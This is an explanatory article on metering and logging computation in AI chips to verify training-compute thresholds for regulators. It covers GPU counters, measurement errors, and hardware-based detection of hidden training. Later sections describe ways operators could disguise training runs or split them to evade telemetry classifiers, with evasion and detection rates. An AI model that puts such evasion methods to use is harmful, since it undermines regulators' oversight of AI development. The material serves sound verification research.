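# Metering and Logging the Computation of AI Chips

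## What is compute metering and why has it been proposed?

Compute metering is a proposal to have AI chips count the work they do and keep a record that nobody can alter undetected. An auditor could read the record, perhaps months later, and work out how much computation went into training a given AI model. The proposal comes from compute governance, a field based on the view that governments can regulate AI partly through the hardware that produces it. Laws in Europe and the United States already impose duties based on the amount of computation used to produce a model, but developers supply that figure themselves, and regulators have little to check it against. Current chips count many events as they work, but no GPU now in use seals those counts in a log that its owner cannot rewrite.

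### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), such as the H100. Google makes its own kind, the TPU. The work these chips do is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The size of a training run is given in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second, and the two units are easy to confuse.

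A neural network consists largely of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly feeds the network data and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. A training run is the whole computation that sets one model's weights, and it may span many separate jobs and several months. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, without changing its weights. The same chips can perform both training and inference.

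No single chip could train a leading model in a useful time, so developers join thousands of them by fast links into a cluster. Take an invented cluster of 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, that trains one model for 90 days. Its utilization, meaning useful operations as a share of the most the chips could perform in that time, is 40%. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run comes to

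20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

One chip working alone at the same rate would need about 4,900 years.

### Why laws count FLOP

Total training FLOP is a rough guide to how capable a model will be. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues described a "scaling law", a mathematical relation in which a network's performance improves as its computation, data and number of weights grow. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) build on that result in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, noting that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical goods from a handful of suppliers. High-end AI chips for data centres also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them affects few other users. A developer can also estimate total FLOP before training begins, when there is no model to test.

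The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the engineering behind such rules, the model's developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

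Both states took their threshold from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report to the federal government any AI system that took more than 10^26 operations to train. It also covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with networking above 100 gigabits per second. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

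The hypothetical cluster would cross the European compute threshold after about two weeks. By the end of its 90 days, it would have reached 62% of the threshold in California and New York. Its peak speed would be a fifth of the old federal threshold.

Whether FLOP is a good trigger is still disputed, and Ansari lists several objections. The computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold soon catches more models than intended. One group of researchers has already recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Distillation, in which a large model teaches a small one, can also produce a capable model that stays under the threshold. Extra computation at inference can make a model more capable without adding to its training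 total. A meter could make the reported number accurate, but it would not resolve these objections, and legislators would still have to decide how much weight to give the number.

### What an outsider can check

Ansari examined EU and US rules and the UK's voluntary testing arrangement, and found that all of them rely on figures from the developers themselves. None has an independent technical way to confirm that a figure is right, or that a developer has disclosed every run it should have.

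Suppose an inspector has counted the chips in the hypothetical cluster and confirmed the dates. Running at full speed without a pause, those chips could have performed at most 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The developer declares 6.2 × 10^25, which is below the American thresholds. Utilization above 64% would have put the run over them. That would be high for a large run, but the inspector cannot rule it out from the chip count and dates. If the run lasted longer than the developer admits, it could have crossed the thresholds at lower utilization. At 40%, the cluster passes 10^26 FLOP on day 145. The inspector also cannot tell whether all 20,000 chips worked on the same model. If half of them spent the period on inference, the declared total is too high.

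Other evidence would narrow this range, and Ansari rates some of it as usable today. Cloud companies already record how many chip-hours each customer consumes, but one company's records don't cover its competitors' machines or chips in a developer's own building. Electricity use reveals a large data centre, but by itself doesn't distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often a test based on electricity use would raise a false alarm. A meter inside the chip would count the operations directly.

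### The tenant and the operator

How well a meter must resist cheating depends on who might cheat. One possible adversary is a tenant, a customer who rents chips from a cloud company. The tenant chooses the code and data and decides when jobs start and stop, but the cloud company controls the building, the network, the electricity supply and the chips' firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware). The company therefore has its own records, which the tenant cannot edit, and an auditor can check the meter's readings against them. The tenant's main option is to split a run across several providers so that each sees only a small part, much as money launderers break up deposits. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, could in theory have passed as 58 separate jobs. Providers would have to share information to notice this, and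 they currently have no routine way to do so.

Metering is much harder when the operator owns the chips, as when Google and Meta train models in their own data centres. Such a company has the control that a tenant and a cloud company would otherwise hold separately. It can change firmware settings, rewrite any log on its own disks, and physically open the machines. Its billing records don't provide an independent check, because it would be billing itself. The count therefore has to come from inside the chip, signed with a key that the owner cannot extract.

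Current security features are of limited use for metering. The H100 has a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor that hides a customer's code and data from whoever runs the machine. It is designed to protect customers who share hardware, and Ansari quotes RAND's finding that such features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

Ansari also ranks adversaries by their resources. Commercial firms would mostly look for flaws in software and firmware, which existing techniques such as signed firmware can address in principle. Well-funded groups outside government could also interfere with a chip's voltage or read secrets from its power draw. States have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits, but only one chip at a time, which is hardly practical across thousands. A state poses a more serious threat if it plants a hidden weakness during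 design or manufacturing. Ansari concludes that meters need to be tamper-evident, so that an attack leaves traces for inspectors to find, but need not be impossible to break. Nuclear inspectors work to roughly the same standard. This standard requires that inspectors can get to the chips, and where the operator is a government, a treaty would have to guarantee that access.

### From a 2023 proposal to the 2026 survey

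The idea took its present form in a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, who proposed that chips regularly save fingerprints of the weights they are training, so that inspectors could check them on a sample of chips. In a 2024 policy report, a team at RAND pointed out that the H100 already tracks its operations, memory accesses, power draw and traffic with other chips, and that designers could adapt these counters. An August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers led to the paper by O'Gara and colleagues, who put the quantity of compute first among the things that hardware could verifiably report. They named resistance to physical tampering and the privacy of chip owners among the unsolved problems.

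By April 2026, Ansari had compared 20 of the proposals, using published literature and no new hardware tests. Where sources disagreed about how ready a mechanism was, Ansari took the more cautious view. Several mechanisms appear at more than one level because they have both an easy and a hard version.

| Rating | What it means | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or functional prototypes exist | Cloud companies' records; software that recognizes training jobs, where providers cooperate; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; refusal of cloud access; export controls; reporting rules based on compute |
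| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Recognition of training jobs that resists evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; location tracking by software; chip registries; attestation (signed statements about a chip's state) with commercial hardware; external limits on cluster size; controls on chipmaking supplies |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | **On-chip metering**; attestation of whole workloads; proof of how a model was trained; a separate "guarantee processor"; attestation that withstands states; off-switches; remote disablement; licences that the hardware enforces |
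| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training that starts only when several parties sign; networking limits inside the chip; remote disablement, judged by its political prospects |

On-chip metering is in the third of four tiers. Ansari counts it among the least mature of the mechanisms that an international treaty would most need. Most methods in the top tier are ones that a national regulator can use on companies in its jurisdiction.

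The rating covers three different designs. The cheapest adapts the counters already in the H100. Nvidia built those for debugging, and they are open to anyone with access to the firmware, so Ansari considers this design the weakest against someone determined to cheat. James Petrie has proposed placing thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with a usage allowance that decreases as the chip runs. At 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari suspects that this transistor budget is too small once designers add protection against electrical attacks.

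In another design, Petrie and colleagues place a guarantee processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to monitor every instruction and data transfer. One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but a single failure would defeat the scheme, and nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip. Ansari suggests using adapted counters domestically, where providers cooperate, and enclosed processors for verification between countries.

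Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and that deploying them widely enough would take another four years. On that estimate, a programme that began now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari worries about the delay because a mandate is practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and China is investing heavily to end that concentration.

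### What Congress is considering

The American bills closest to passage deal with where chips are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025 to stop chips from being smuggled to China. It would have the Commerce Department require location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. The bill addresses how chips are used only in a follow-up study, which would cover "workload verification methods", or ways of confirming what a chip is computing, among other topics.

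The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026 for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), drops that phrase. Commerce would have to require a reliable way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted an exported chip. On-site audits would qualify, as would statements from trusted companies that they still hold all their chips, or timed signals between a chip and a trusted server. The amendment neither requires counting operations nor gives Commerce the power to demand a kill switch. It also exempts chips inside the United States, including those in American developers' domestic clusters.

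Metering could still be introduced indirectly, because later reviews may consider "any other method" of preventing unauthorized use of exported chips. Commerce may also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and an auditor would need a record like this before adding up usage logs.

Even location tracking has met resistance. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Nvidia did not comment. Ansari's ratings support Foster's account, at least for tracking by software, which Ansari rates one tier above metering.

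The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its own (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). A July bulletin from Senator Banks's office (2026) says the Chip Security Act in the Senate's package would require businesses to track their AI chips abroad, and does not mention what the chips compute. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to attach the Act and two other export-control bills to the final defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that congressional leaders had already agreed to attach them and that the text could appear within the week.

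## What should an AI chip count?

A law that required AI chips to keep a usage log would have to specify what to record. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that secure meters should count arithmetic operations, instructions of all kinds, data moved to and from memory, data sent off the chip, and use of the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. Powered-on hours and clock cycles are simpler to record. A hash of the weights is a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change. It can show which model a chip was working on, though it contains no count.

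*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, an Nvidia study by Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), describes the overhead of reading a chip's existing counters as negligible. Protecting the readings adds more overhead. Encryption would let one chip confirm that data came from another metered chip. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fast links would take about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting its memory traffic about 11%. They guess that a mechanism becomes a significant burden when it adds 1–2% to costs in ordinary circumstances, or 5% where regulations require it.

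| Quantity | What it reveals about run size | What it misses | Cost in circuitry or speed | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered-on hours | A ceiling, after multiplying by peak speed | Whether the chip did any work | Very low; needs a trustworthy clock | Idle time; faster chip models |
| Clock cycles | A somewhat lower ceiling, because chips often run below their top clock speed | Whether a cycle did any arithmetic | Very low; one counter | Waiting for data or for other chips |
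| Matrix operations, by number format | The total itself | Which model the work served, and whether it was training | A counter for each format, with regular saves to permanent memory | Padding, repeated work and skipped zeros |
| Memory traffic | Little alone; beside an operation count, a clue to training or inference | The number of operations | Low for a count, high with encryption | Number format; how many answers the chip generates at once |
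| Bytes sent to other chips | Which chips may have shared a job | Work done inside each chip | Low for a count, moderate with encryption | Training methods that communicate less |
| Hashes of weights | Nothing directly; they tie a chip to a model | The amount of work | A brief freeze of the chip, which can hold up the others | Programs that keep weights in different parts of memory |

### The example cluster, meter by meter

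In the example cluster of 20,000 chips, meters that recorded only powered-on time would show, after 90 days,

20,000 × 90 × 24 = 43.2 million chip-hours.

At the chips' peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, this gives the same ceiling that an inspector could work out from the chip count and dates:

43.2 million × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP.

The meters would log the same hours for a run at 40% utilization as for one at 70%, but only the second would pass the threshold of 10^26 operations in California and New York. A regulator could instead cap chip-hours. A limit of 27.8 million would guarantee that no run on these chips passed 10^26 operations, but it would stop the example cluster on day 58, when it had done only 4 × 10^25.

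Chip-hours are more useful as an early warning. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and set alerts at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. However, the conversion from chip-hours to FLOP has to change with each hardware generation. Nvidia's GB200, for example, has about two and a half times the peak speed of the H100 in the same number format.

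Counting clock cycles lowers the ceiling a little, because chips slow their clocks to control heat and power draw, and each cycle allows only a fixed amount of arithmetic. When Pedersen and colleagues ran large matrix multiplications back to back on an H100, its clock averaged 1,352 MHz, against a maximum of 1,830 MHz for matrix work in the common formats. At the same ratio, 74%, the example cluster's ceiling would fall to 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP, still above the threshold.

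The remaining gap comes from cycles in which the tensor cores do nothing, usually because they are waiting. Suppose they are active in 54% of cycles. Utilization is then 0.54 × 0.74, or about 40%, and the total comes to

1.56 × 10^26 × 0.40 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The run is now below the threshold, provided the counters are accurate. A meter could count only the arithmetic in the tensor cores and miss little, because matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the operations in a typical layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models.

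### Number formats

This calculation assumed that every number was 16 bits long. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can multiply more of them in each cycle. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats and twice that in 8-bit. The GB200 adds a 4-bit format with a theoretical peak four times its 16-bit rate. In Nvidia's tests on large matrices, 8-bit operations ran about 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit ones, and 4-bit operations ran about 3.4 times as fast.

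The counter for tensor-core activity records busy cycles but not the number format. If the example cluster switched to 8-bit numbers and kept its tensor cores busy for the same share of the time, it could perform 1.24 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the threshold, but its hours, cycles and activity readings would not change. The meter therefore needs a separate count for each format, which would also let legislators weight the formats differently.

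A single conversion factor for the whole run would not work either, because developers mix number formats. If half of a run's operations are 16-bit, with a peak of 10^15 per second, and half are 8-bit, with a peak of 2 × 10^15, the effective peak is 1.33 × 10^15. The mix can also change during a run. Pedersen and colleagues followed a training run on 6,144 GPUs that used three formats but switched to 16-bit alone whenever engineers were debugging it. During those periods, the run's FLOP per second stayed roughly constant, but the tensor cores were busy more of the time.

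The count has to come from the circuits that perform the operations, because the developer's code doesn't reliably show which number format the chip uses. For example, Nvidia's software library sometimes sends multiplications in a format called TF32 to circuits built for 16-bit numbers.

### Sparse models

Many large models are now "mixtures of experts". Their weights form groups, and each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few groups. Beam, the model in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has 501.3 billion weights but uses only 23.4 billion for each token. Its developers pretrained it (gave it its initial training) on 23.8 trillion tokens.

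A common rule of thumb estimates training computation at six operations per weight per token. For Beam's pretraining, this gives 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP if all the weights are counted, about seven times the European threshold, and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if only the active weights are counted, a third of the threshold. The second figure is much closer to the work the chips performed and to what a hardware meter would record. An auditor who used the model's full size would overestimate the run's computation by a factor of 21.

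Developers' own software can make a similar mistake. Pedersen and colleagues examined a mixture-of-experts job on 288 GPUs in which the experts worked on a compressed form of the data. The training software's formula did not account for the compression, so it overstated the number of operations about threefold.

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can also exploit sparsity inside the chip, by skipping half of the multiplications in a matrix when two of every four weights are zero. The company quotes a doubled peak speed for such work. That figure includes the skipped multiplications, so a meter's rules would have to state whether to count them. But when a matrix doesn't fit the fixed-size tiles in which the chip processes it, software fills the gaps with zeros, and the chip multiplies those too. This padding increases the number of multiplications by 2–3% on average for large, well-aligned matrices,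 and can increase it by more than 50% for small ones.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Developers now use this method heavily after pretraining to improve reasoning. Generating the attempts, called sampling, doesn't change the weights, so the chip does the same work as when it answers a customer's question. Sampling also uses computation repeatedly during training. Each update changes the model, so it must keep generating new samples, as the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

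Published figures for sampling's share of this stage range from about half to more than 90%, partly because researchers measure different things. Reflection AI trained Beam by reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs. Its configuration allowed up to 8,576 GPUs for sampling and 1,920 for updating the weights, which gave sampling 82% of the capacity. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, reports 20 machines for sampling and 8 for training with the 32-billion-weight version. For the 7-billion-weight version, it estimates that sampling took 14 times as much compute as training. *T1* (2026), on agents that work in a computer terminal, describes splitting the chips almost evenly between sampling and training.

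Sampling takes a larger share of the time when answers are longer. In *History Rhymes* (2025), it took 84–91% of the time when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when they could run to 32,000 or more. *SortedRL* (2026) gives a lower figure for the 16,000-token limit, 70% of computational resources.

Sampling's share of the operations can be far smaller. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts two operations per weight for each token the model generates, and six for each token used in an update. If the developer uses every sample once, sampling accounts for two of every eight operations, or 25%. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, use the same total of eight in experiments with chess-playing models. If the developer discards three samples in four, the share rises to eight of every fourteen operations, or 57%.

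Sampling takes so much time for so few operations because memory limits its speed. To generate a token, the chip must load the weights it needs from memory. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a chip generating a single answer performs about one operation per byte loaded. An H100 can perform about 330 operations in the time it takes to load one byte. Generating many answers together increases the operations per byte, because each loaded weight is used for all of them. Chips also wait for the longest answer in a batch. In one case in *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the sampling phase.

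Chip-hours would therefore greatly overstate the operations in a reinforcement-learning run, while an auditor who excluded everything that resembled inference would understate them. If all 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the example cluster came from reinforcement learning with three samples in four discarded, the auditor would count only 2.7 × 10^25. *Planner-R1* (2025) notes that VERL, a common training framework, already leaves out sampling by reporting utilization only for weight updates. The trainer utilization in *ThunderSync* (2026) also excludes sampling operations.

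Petrie and Aarne worry about a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre for inference when all of it is working on one training run. Even without any deception, Beam's reinforcement learning could have made four-fifths of the chips appear to be serving customers. An auditor would have to know whether the generated text went to customers or back into training, which operation counts cannot show.

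### A total, a time series or a full list

The smallest useful record is a single total per chip, kept in a counter that can only go up and holds its value when the power is off. Permanent memory is too slow to update after every operation and wears out with frequent writing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the value about once an hour, with a capacitor to power one last save if the power fails.

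A total sets an upper limit on the computation any one model received. If the example cluster's 20,000 counters rose by a combined 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP between two inspections, no model could have received more than that from these chips in the period, and the auditor doesn't need to know how the developer divided the work. Once the total passes the threshold, the auditor can no longer use it to rule out a run above the threshold. After a year at the same rate, the counters would total 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which could be one very large run or several small ones.

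A time series, such as one reading every minute, supports claims about when a chip was in use and when it was idle. It can also show whether thousands of chips started and stopped together, as they would in one large job. Six readings a minute, at eight bytes each, would take about 6 megabytes per chip over 90 days. The readings also give evidence about the type of work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw, network traffic and memory bandwidth. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against operators who deliberately disguise their work. Even a correct classification would not show which model the chips were training.

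A chip could log hashes of a model's weights for an auditor to match later to the developer's training records. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) uses a rate of one hash per chip every ten days on average, at random moments. The chip's firmware would first have to find the weights in memory, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell training from other heavy computation such as climate modelling.

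A full list records each operation and the data that went in and out. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 10 kilobytes per second for each chip, or about 1.6 million gigabytes for the example cluster's 90 days. From this list, an auditor could work out the total computation used for one particular model. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching a "receipt" to each intermediate result as it passes between chips. Adding up the receipts, back to the random numbers with which training began, gives the FLOP used to produce the finished weights. Receipts could also support negative claims, for example that a company running physical simulations did no AI work in a given month.

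A full list would also expose much of how a developer trains its models. Petrie and Aarne instead suggest a running tally that travels with the data and records how much work each chip has done, but not which operations it performed. They acknowledge that the tally may miss work that never leads to a message to another chip, such as failed attempts at generating examples of reasoning.

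## How far can existing GPU counters be trusted?

An auditor today would have to start with the readings from Nvidia's own software. If the owner runs the machine honestly, these readings are good enough to estimate the FLOP of a large training job to within about 10%, but they have almost no protection against an owner who wants to change them.

Three Nvidia tools measure GPU activity in increasing detail. The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) reports basic measurements such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) adds averages from counters inside the chip, including one for the tensor cores. Nsight Compute, which programmers use to find out why their code is slow, gives far more detail about each kernel (a single program that software launches on a GPU).

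### What the readings mean

The best-known reading, "GPU utilization", is a poor measure of how much arithmetic a chip does. Nvidia's *nvmlUtilization_t* page defines it as the percentage of a sample period during which at least one kernel was running. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second. A kernel that continuously occupies only a fifth of the chip's processing units therefore gives a reading of 100%. In the example cluster, the reading could stay at 100% for all 90 days whether the chips performed 40% or 70% of the operations they could.

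DCGM comes closer. Its "SM activity" is the share of time in which the processing units had work assigned to them, averaged over the whole chip, so the same kernel would score 20%. A unit waiting for data still counts as active. "Tensor activity" covers only the tensor cores and is the share of cycles in which they were working. According to Nvidia's *Profiling* documentation, a value of 20% could mean that a fifth of the units worked at full capacity, that all of them worked at a fifth of capacity, or that all of them worked at full capacity for a fifth of the time. The amount of work is the same in all three cases, so an auditor who only wants the total doesn't need to tell them apart.

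DCGM's record can have gaps for innocent reasons. DCGM takes a reading once a second by default and ten times a second at most. Some chips can't collect every metric at once, so DCGM alternates between groups of metrics and estimates the rest, which produces false zeros at high sampling rates. Nsight Compute needs the same counters, so an administrator has to pause DCGM before using it, and DCGM then returns blanks for every GPU it manages on that machine. An operator who owns the machine is also its administrator, so an auditor who finds a blank hour can't tell whether the operator was debugging or hiding work.

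Nvidia also offers a monitoring service for fleets of GPUs. According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the service collects each enrolled GPU's serial number, clock speed and memory use, along with a lifetime count of memory errors that can only rise. Nvidia's chips therefore already keep a permanent count of memory errors, though not of operations.

### From tensor activity to FLOP

The example cluster's tensor cores were active in 54% of cycles and its clocks ran at 74% of their maximum, which gave a utilization of 40%. That calculation follows a formula from Pedersen and colleagues:

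utilization ≈ tensor activity × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

Multiplying the result by the chip's peak speed and the time elapsed gives total FLOP. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is the product of its 132 processing units, the 4,096 operations each can perform per cycle, and their maximum clock speed of 1,830 MHz. The rest of the chip can run faster, at 1,980 MHz, and an auditor who used that clock speed instead would underestimate utilization by about 8%.

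Ignoring the clock causes a larger error. In a demonstration in Nvidia's documentation, an A100 shows tensor activity of about 93% while performing about 253 trillion operations per second, which is 81% of its advertised peak of 312 trillion. Multiplying that peak by 93% would therefore overstate the work by about 15%.

Nsight Compute allows a more direct count. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of neural networks on small devices, used it to check estimates of their FLOP. The study added up additions, multiplications and fused instructions, counting each fused instruction twice because it does one addition and one multiplication. It multiplied the number of tensor instructions by 2,048 to match the design of its GPU. This method needs the right multiplier for each chip, because any error in the multiplier carries through to the total.

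### Measured errors

Pedersen and colleagues tested their formula on 500 random matrix multiplications for each of seven combinations of chip and number format. The average error ranged from 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points of utilization. Padding caused most of the error by inflating the estimates. Correcting for it brought at least 95% of the estimates within 2 points in every combination. On an H100 with 16-bit numbers, the average error fell from 1.9 points to 0.06. But the correction relied on a separate pass with Nsight Compute for each multiplication, which an auditor couldn't do throughout a real run.

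The clock reading adds some noise because DCGM averages tensor activity over each interval but samples the clock speed at a single instant. On a busy H100, the clock speed varied between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz. The resulting error is small over time, staying below 0.22 points with one reading every 30 seconds for 50 minutes.

Errors were larger on real training jobs. The same team compared the formula with figures from the training software for 608 jobs that an internal Nvidia research group ran on a commercial GPU cluster. The averages were nearly identical, at 25.0% and 25.1%, but the two figures for a given job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. The correlation was 0.53 across all jobs and 0.78, the paper's headline figure, after the team excluded 82 jobs in which the software had miscounted its own operations. Where the figures for the remaining jobs differ, the comparison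 can't show which is wrong.

Large jobs matched better, with an average difference of 4.1 percentage points or less in every group of jobs with 768 or more GPUs. An error of that size would put the example cluster's run between 5.6 × 10^25 and 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold of 10^26. If the meter had shown a utilization of 62%, the same error could have put the run on either side of the threshold.

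Researchers have known since at least 2013 that counters in ordinary processors (CPUs) can overcount, or give different results when the same program runs twice. *BayesPerf* (2021), which uses statistics to reduce such errors, cites a paper from that year on both faults. *Crossing the Architectural Barrier* (2018) measured the variation between runs on Intel and ARM processors. The variation was below 1% for most programs, but reached 57% for one program's count of cache misses, which occur when data isn't in the processor's fastest memory. That program had very few misses, so a small disturbance changed the count by a large percentage. A training run performs trillions of tensor operations every second, so this kind of noise should barely affect their count.

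Researchers still normally repeat measurements on GPUs. *Estimating GPU Roofline Arithmetic Intensity with Off-the-Shelf LLMs and Compiler Artifacts* (2026) averages its FLOP and memory counts over ten trials for each of 179 cases. In a February 2024 post on Nvidia's developer forum, *DCGM_FI_PROF_SM_ACTIVE is showing a value higher than 100% for MIG devices*, a user described impossible activity readings, above 100%, on an A100 divided into smaller virtual GPUs. An auditor's software would need rules for handling such readings.

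A more serious weakness is how the counts leave the chip. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces their route. Each processing unit and each section of memory has its own counters, and an H100 offers 2,785 kinds of raw count. When a kernel finishes, Nvidia's software copies the values into the host computer's ordinary memory. A closed-source library then combines them into sums and averages, which are all the user normally sees.

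Wang and colleagues worked out the layout of the data and recovered the separate values. They recalculated about 44,000 of Nvidia's metrics for the processing units of an H20, a related chip, and every one matched exactly. This confirms that Nvidia's library adds up the values correctly, but not that the counters are accurate. The work also shows that the raw values are stored unsigned in memory that the operator controls.

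### The cost of detail

Nsight Compute is too slow to leave running. WAVE, a 2026 system that tells different kinds of inference apart with 87–93% accuracy, uses Nsight Compute to read 24 counters for every kernel. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts WAVE's overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%. At 1,200%, a job takes 13 times as long, so the example cluster's 90-day run would last more than three years. At 5,300%, it would last about 13 years.

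Reading NVML once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip. Rahman (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and Tajdari (University of Virginia) studied how much an auditor could infer from those readings alone.

### Recognizing training from nine signals

The system uses nine signals: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processing units and memory, and the amounts of data sent and received over PCIe, the chip's connection to its host computer. None of these signals contains a model's weights or data.

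They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference runs, and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the outputs of 400 decision trees, then labelled each window as training or not.

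The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed 1.1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. At that rate, if 20,000 chips were all serving customers, about 600 would be wrongly flagged at any given moment. A regulator could raise the threshold for flagging a chip, but would then miss more training.

The method works because training and inference use a chip differently. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, because software also has to work backwards through the network to adjust the weights, and this extra work uses energy. But the classifier can't identify training only from how hard a chip is working, and also needs the pattern over time. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100, and in 35% of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training.

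The researchers then ran five rounds in which they designed new disguises, tested them on the current classifier, and retrained it. After retraining, it recognized every disguise it had been trained on. In a harder test, they left one kind of disguise out of the training examples and checked whether the classifier could still recognize it.

| Round | Kind of disguise | Detected by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detected by one that had seen other disguises, but not this one |
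|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Passing training off as inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of methods | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Spreading training across chips to hide its pattern | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Disguises made with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

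In the fifth round, the evader could study the classifier from round four and escaped it up to 94% of the time. The retrained classifier's lowest detection rate for a disguise it had not seen was 43%. That disguise adjusts only a small part of a model and hides this among a large amount of other work. Nobody would train a frontier model from scratch that way, and diluting a large run so heavily would make it far slower.

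The multi-GPU result matters most for governance, because every large run uses many chips. Rahman and Tajdari credit it partly to distinctive traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in one machine. But none of their nine signals measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier could only have detected it indirectly, if at all. They also tested at most eight GPUs in one machine, while the example cluster would fill 2,500 such machines. They disguised workloads using a standard programming framework, and an operator who wrote custom kernels might disguise them better. Their listed training categories don't include reinforcement learning, where sampling resembles inference.

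Even a perfect classifier would not measure how much computation a training run used. If it labelled all 20,000 chips as training for 90 days, the auditor could rule out a claim that half of them had been serving customers, but would still know only the maximum computation possible in those chip-hours. To work out the actual total, the auditor would also need tensor activity and clock speed.

All of these results assume honest readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that three hardware protections would have to be in place before anyone could rely on the classifier against an operator:

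- **A protected route from the counters.** The monitoring software must read values that the operator can't alter first.
- **Signed readings.** A key held in the chip must sign the telemetry, with safeguards against replaying an old recording.
- **Verified monitoring software.** The chip must confirm that nobody has swapped the classifier for one that labels everything as inference.

### Testing a chip that nobody trusts

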